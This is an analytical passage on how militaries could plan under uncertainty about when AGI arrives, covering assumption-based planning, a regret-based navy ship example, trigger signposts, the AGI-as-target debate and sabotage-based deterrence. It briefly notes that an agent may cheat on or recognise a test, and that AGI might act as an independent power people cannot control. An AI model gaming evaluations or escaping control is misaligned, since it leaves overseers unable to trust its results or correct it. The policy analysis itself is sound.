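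An army could test its plan for supply headquarters by varying its assumptions about how quickly task horizons double, how far military work lags behind the benchmarks, and how soon a rival gets the same agents. If the plan failed only when progress was fast and the lag was short, officials could track progress and the lag instead of arguing about the date of AGI. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to the mix of munitions the United States should buy, and *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended it to the US Air Force.

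But the results depend on the model, and nobody has a tested model of how AI would change a war. They also depend on which futures the analysts include. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't therefore have a 60 per cent chance of failing, and an analyst who adds enough strange futures can make any plan look bad. Including too narrow a range of futures also causes errors. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to full compensation and found that almost any other assumption reversed the conclusion.

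### Assumption-based planning

A staff without a computer model can use assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps. Suppose an army plans to halve its number of supply planners by 2031 and rely on a commercial AI agent.

1. List the important assumptions. The army assumes that the agent will be reliable and that the supplier will keep providing it.
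2. Identify the assumptions that could fail within the planning horizon. The supplier might go bankrupt or quarrel with the government.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is getting weaker. One might be the supplier's refusal to renew another ministry's contract.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. The army could negotiate a contract that forbids the supplier to switch off the service.
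5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The army could keep a second model on its own computers and train some reservists as planners.

Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, focuses on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. These often go unnoticed because everyone in the organisation shares them. To help officers think beyond current trends, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine they had slept for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new role. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter most. Officers today might ask whether people still write orders, or whether any country can hide a submarine.

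It is hard to show that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove it, and they judge its success by whether planners find it useful, which is weak evidence. Dewar gives a more revealing case from late 2000, which shows that finding a bad assumption helps only if somebody acts on it in time. His team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

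### An invented example with three plans

Suppose a navy is ordering supply ships that will enter service in 2040. It could commit now to a design that AI runs with almost no crew. It could stage the decision by ordering a crewed ship with spare power and space for computers, then switching to the AI design if a trigger it has set occurs. Or it could wait, ordering an ordinary ship and reconsidering later. "Early" means that AGI arrives before 2040. The losses below are invented and combine wasted money with military disadvantage.

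| Plan | Loss if AGI is early | Loss if AGI is late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Stage, with a trigger | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If p is the probability that AGI is early, the expected losses are:

Commit = 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

Stage = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Wait = 10p

Staging is better than waiting when p is above 25 per cent (2 + 2p < 10p), and committing is better than staging when p is above about 67 per cent (6 − 4p < 2 + 2p).

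Regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the loss from the best plan for the future that occurs. If AGI arrives early, the best plan is to commit, with a loss of 2, so a navy that waited would have a regret of 8. If AGI arrives late, waiting loses nothing, so a navy that committed would have a regret of 6. Staging has a regret of at most 2 in either case. Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest requires no probabilities, so the method is useful to people who think nobody can estimate them.

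The navy needs a precise forecast only near 25 and 67 per cent, where the best plan changes. Forecasters who say 30, 45 and 60 per cent disagree a lot about AGI, but all three should choose staging. Forecasters who say 20 and 30 per cent should choose different plans, but even then a small error adds little to the expected loss. If the true probability is 20 per cent, staging has an expected loss of 2.4, compared with 2 for waiting. If the navy waits because it believes the probability is 10 per cent when it is really 60 per cent, its expected loss is 6, almost twice as much as if it had staged.

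Real forecasters disagree by more than that. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, which favours waiting. The AI Futures Project puts the chance at up to 65 per cent before 2028, so its figure for 2039 would probably favour committing. If that figure were 80 per cent and the navy trusted both groups equally, its own estimate would be 50 per cent, which favours staging.

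Staging looks good partly because the example assumes that the trigger works. If the trigger misses half of early arrivals, the navy loses 10 in those cases, as it would by waiting. The average loss from staging when AGI is early then rises from 4 to 7, and staging has the lowest expected loss only if p is between 40 and 44 per cent. If the trigger misses more than about 56 per cent of early arrivals, staging never has the lowest expected loss. The navy might therefore gain more from testing its trigger than from commissioning another survey about AGI.

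### Signposts that could serve as triggers

Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine. In one future they considered, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. They concluded that even if the UN stepped into three of the next four conflicts, planners couldn't be sure it had taken over that role. A run of impressive AI releases is similarly ambiguous.

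A defence ministry could consider the following signposts. The thresholds are illustrations.

| Signpost | Possible trigger | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results on the ministry's own unpublished planning tasks | Officers accept 80 of 100 month-long plans without major changes | The agent may cheat or recognise the test, and the tasks may be tidier than war |
| AI speeding up AI research | Outside evaluators find that two developers have doubled their pace | Estimates vary with the method, and companies control the evidence |
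| Everyday use | Half of staff officers rely on agents daily for six months | Officers may use them only for trivial jobs, and a rival may adopt faster |
| A rival's use of chips | The rival moves a large share from customers to research | A chip shortage looks similar, and the rival can stage or hide the change |

Anthropic has already described a signpost of the second kind. It warned in its revised share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193*. This statement is more credible than an interview because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But companies also list risks to protect themselves, so they have a reason to warn too readily. A ministry should therefore ask to see the evidence before it redesigns a ship in response to the warning.

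Adoption figures can be ambiguous. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use of generative AI at 62 per cent in May 2026, but only about a quarter of those users, or roughly 15 per cent of people, use it daily. Use at work fell in one survey but kept growing in others, so whether a trigger based on a single survey is met might depend on which survey the ministry chose.

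A company's announcement that it has built AGI would be a poor trigger, because the company chooses the definition and may profit from the announcement. Microsoft and OpenAI's contract had such a trigger. According to *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI and end Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032.

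A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the navy needs 24 months to change its design and wants to finish by the time agents can complete a working year of 2,000 hours as one task. If the task horizon doubles every four months, the navy must start when the horizon reaches about 31 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the navy can wait until about 186 hours. Judging by benchmark extrapolations, the best models were probably near or past the 31-hour threshold by September 2026, but judging by data from real work inside OpenAI and Google, they were far below it. The navy has to decide which measure counts before it sees the results, because otherwise its officials will choose the one that supports the design they already want.

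Combining signposts can help. If three independent signposts each detect 80 per cent of early arrivals and each have a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, requiring at least two of them would detect 90 per cent of early arrivals, with about a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Requiring all three would detect only 51 per cent, and missing the other 49 per cent would make staging almost useless in the example. Real signposts are less independent than this, since one powerful new model could affect all of them.

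### Should AGI be a planning target?

Jim Mitre of RAND argued that it should in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could match a million of the world's best programmers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, sets out problems that he and his colleague Joel Predd had identified:

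- AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that prevents the victim from retaliating.
- It might shift the balance of power more broadly, for example by helping forces that search over forces that hide.
- It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act as an independent power that people can't control.
- The race to build it might cause a crisis or a war, whether or not anyone succeeds.

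His case for planning depends on four premises. AGI has to be plausible within the planning period, and it has to affect security faster than governments could respond without preparation. The concept of AGI has to be clear enough to plan around, and the preparations have to be worth more than whatever they displace.

The best-known opposing case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They dispute the speed of the effects and mostly leave the first premise unchallenged, because they think their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They argue that companies have to turn a new method into products and organisations then have to change how they work, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station,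 until their owners redesigned the buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Events in 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but so far without large effects on employment. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls its adoption ordinary, even boring. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption is slow and that there are firm limits on the speed of AI progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already out of date or soon will be. AI systems had roughly caught up with professional forecasters by the summer, so the forecasting prediction looks doubtful.

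A larger problem for a defence ministry is that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. In their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they also accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational change. A criminal group can use a new hacking agent the day it gets one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools, often with better access to the systems being tested, but they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

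The adoption argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt a sudden shift in the general balance of power, but little reason to doubt the sudden arrival of new cyberweapons. Mitre says that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. There is some recent evidence that new capabilities can appear suddenly. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption after new discoveries about cryptography. But a discovery that leaves time for a public warning is still far from a weapon that wins a war immediately.

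A separate objection is that "AGI" is too vague. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a declaration of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. They also point out that a definition based on economically valuable work keeps changing, because once machines do a job cheaply, it loses much of its value and people turn to other work. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, reply that the threshold may be unknowable but that increasingly advanced AI will transform armed forces either way. This is a good reason to plan for advanced AI, but it also implies that planners can do without the threshold, as the end of OpenAI's AGI clause suggests too. A navy needs to know when AI agents can run an engine room, and it can test that without deciding whether they are generally intelligent.

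Critics also worry that AGI distracts governments from present needs. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made this argument early, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI was already short of staff in early 2026, and an analyst assigned to AGI scenarios can't also test this year's targeting software. Supporters of AGI planning can reply that many preparations are useful now. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as central to national AI strategy, and Narayanan and Kapoor want "no regret" policies such as early-warning systems, more technical experts in government and better defences.

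That agreement covers much of what a ministry should do first, but it doesn't extend to measures that help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because these spread power and help defenders, but admit that openness could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while preparing to change course, which is close to a staged plan with signposts. A ministry that accepts most of their argument would still need to watch for AGI-level abilities.

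### When a forecast changes the future

Rivals and companies may react to a forecast about AGI, whereas a water agency's forecast doesn't affect the rain. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

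Critics said the commission had little evidence that China was running such a race. Public evidence since then suggests that China's leaders care most about using AI widely. But if the United States had begun a crash programme, China would have had a strong reason to start one too, and the commission's warning would then have looked correct. Mitre similarly says that what countries believe about AGI could become as important as the technology. The missile gap, for example, did not exist, but belief in it helped build support for more American missiles.

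Supporters of the proposal could answer that waiting for proof could risk losing a race that China had started in secret. That risk is serious, but it doesn't justify starting with the most provocative response. The government could protect model developers against theft, improve intelligence on Chinese laboratories and reserve electricity for new data centres without announcing a race. A year later, Congress passed Section 1535, which created a committee rather than a crash programme.

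A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026, two of its authors joined others in an essay calling for governments to slow the development of superintelligence. They hope development will take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. If governments do this and AGI arrives in 2036, the early forecast will look wrong even if it correctly described what would have happened without the delay.

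### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using rivals' fear of AGI to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it, and so threaten its rivals, or lose control of it, and so threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If each state expects this, none will try to dominate the others.

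The possible methods range from spying and cyberattacks to strikes on power plants. A forum post about *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that this sounds like a hot war, and that the proposal rejects a negotiated halt as unrealistic while accepting something much more violent. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They think states will be tempted to attack anyway, so governments should add measures to make the situation more stable.

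Deterrence of this kind depends on knowing how close a rival is, as Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Nuclear powers can see a missile launch, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look like any other. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of the projects an agency examines is close to superintelligence, and that the agency recognises 90 per cent of those but wrongly raises the alarm about 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 projects, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be mistaken in about two-thirds of its attacks.

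Real agencies might do worse, because states could respond to the threat by hiding their data centres or spreading them among cities, making false alarms more common. The proposal is more convincing as a description of the pressures on governments than as a policy they could safely rely on.

These problems affect the Steering Committee because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of its report, and Chinese planners will read it. A single early date for Chinese AGI could encourage both countries to race. The committee could instead give separate probabilities for Chinese AGI under different American policies, such as a crash programme, the current pace and a negotiated slowdown. Readers could then see how much of the danger depends on what the United States does, and later reviewers would know which forecast to score.
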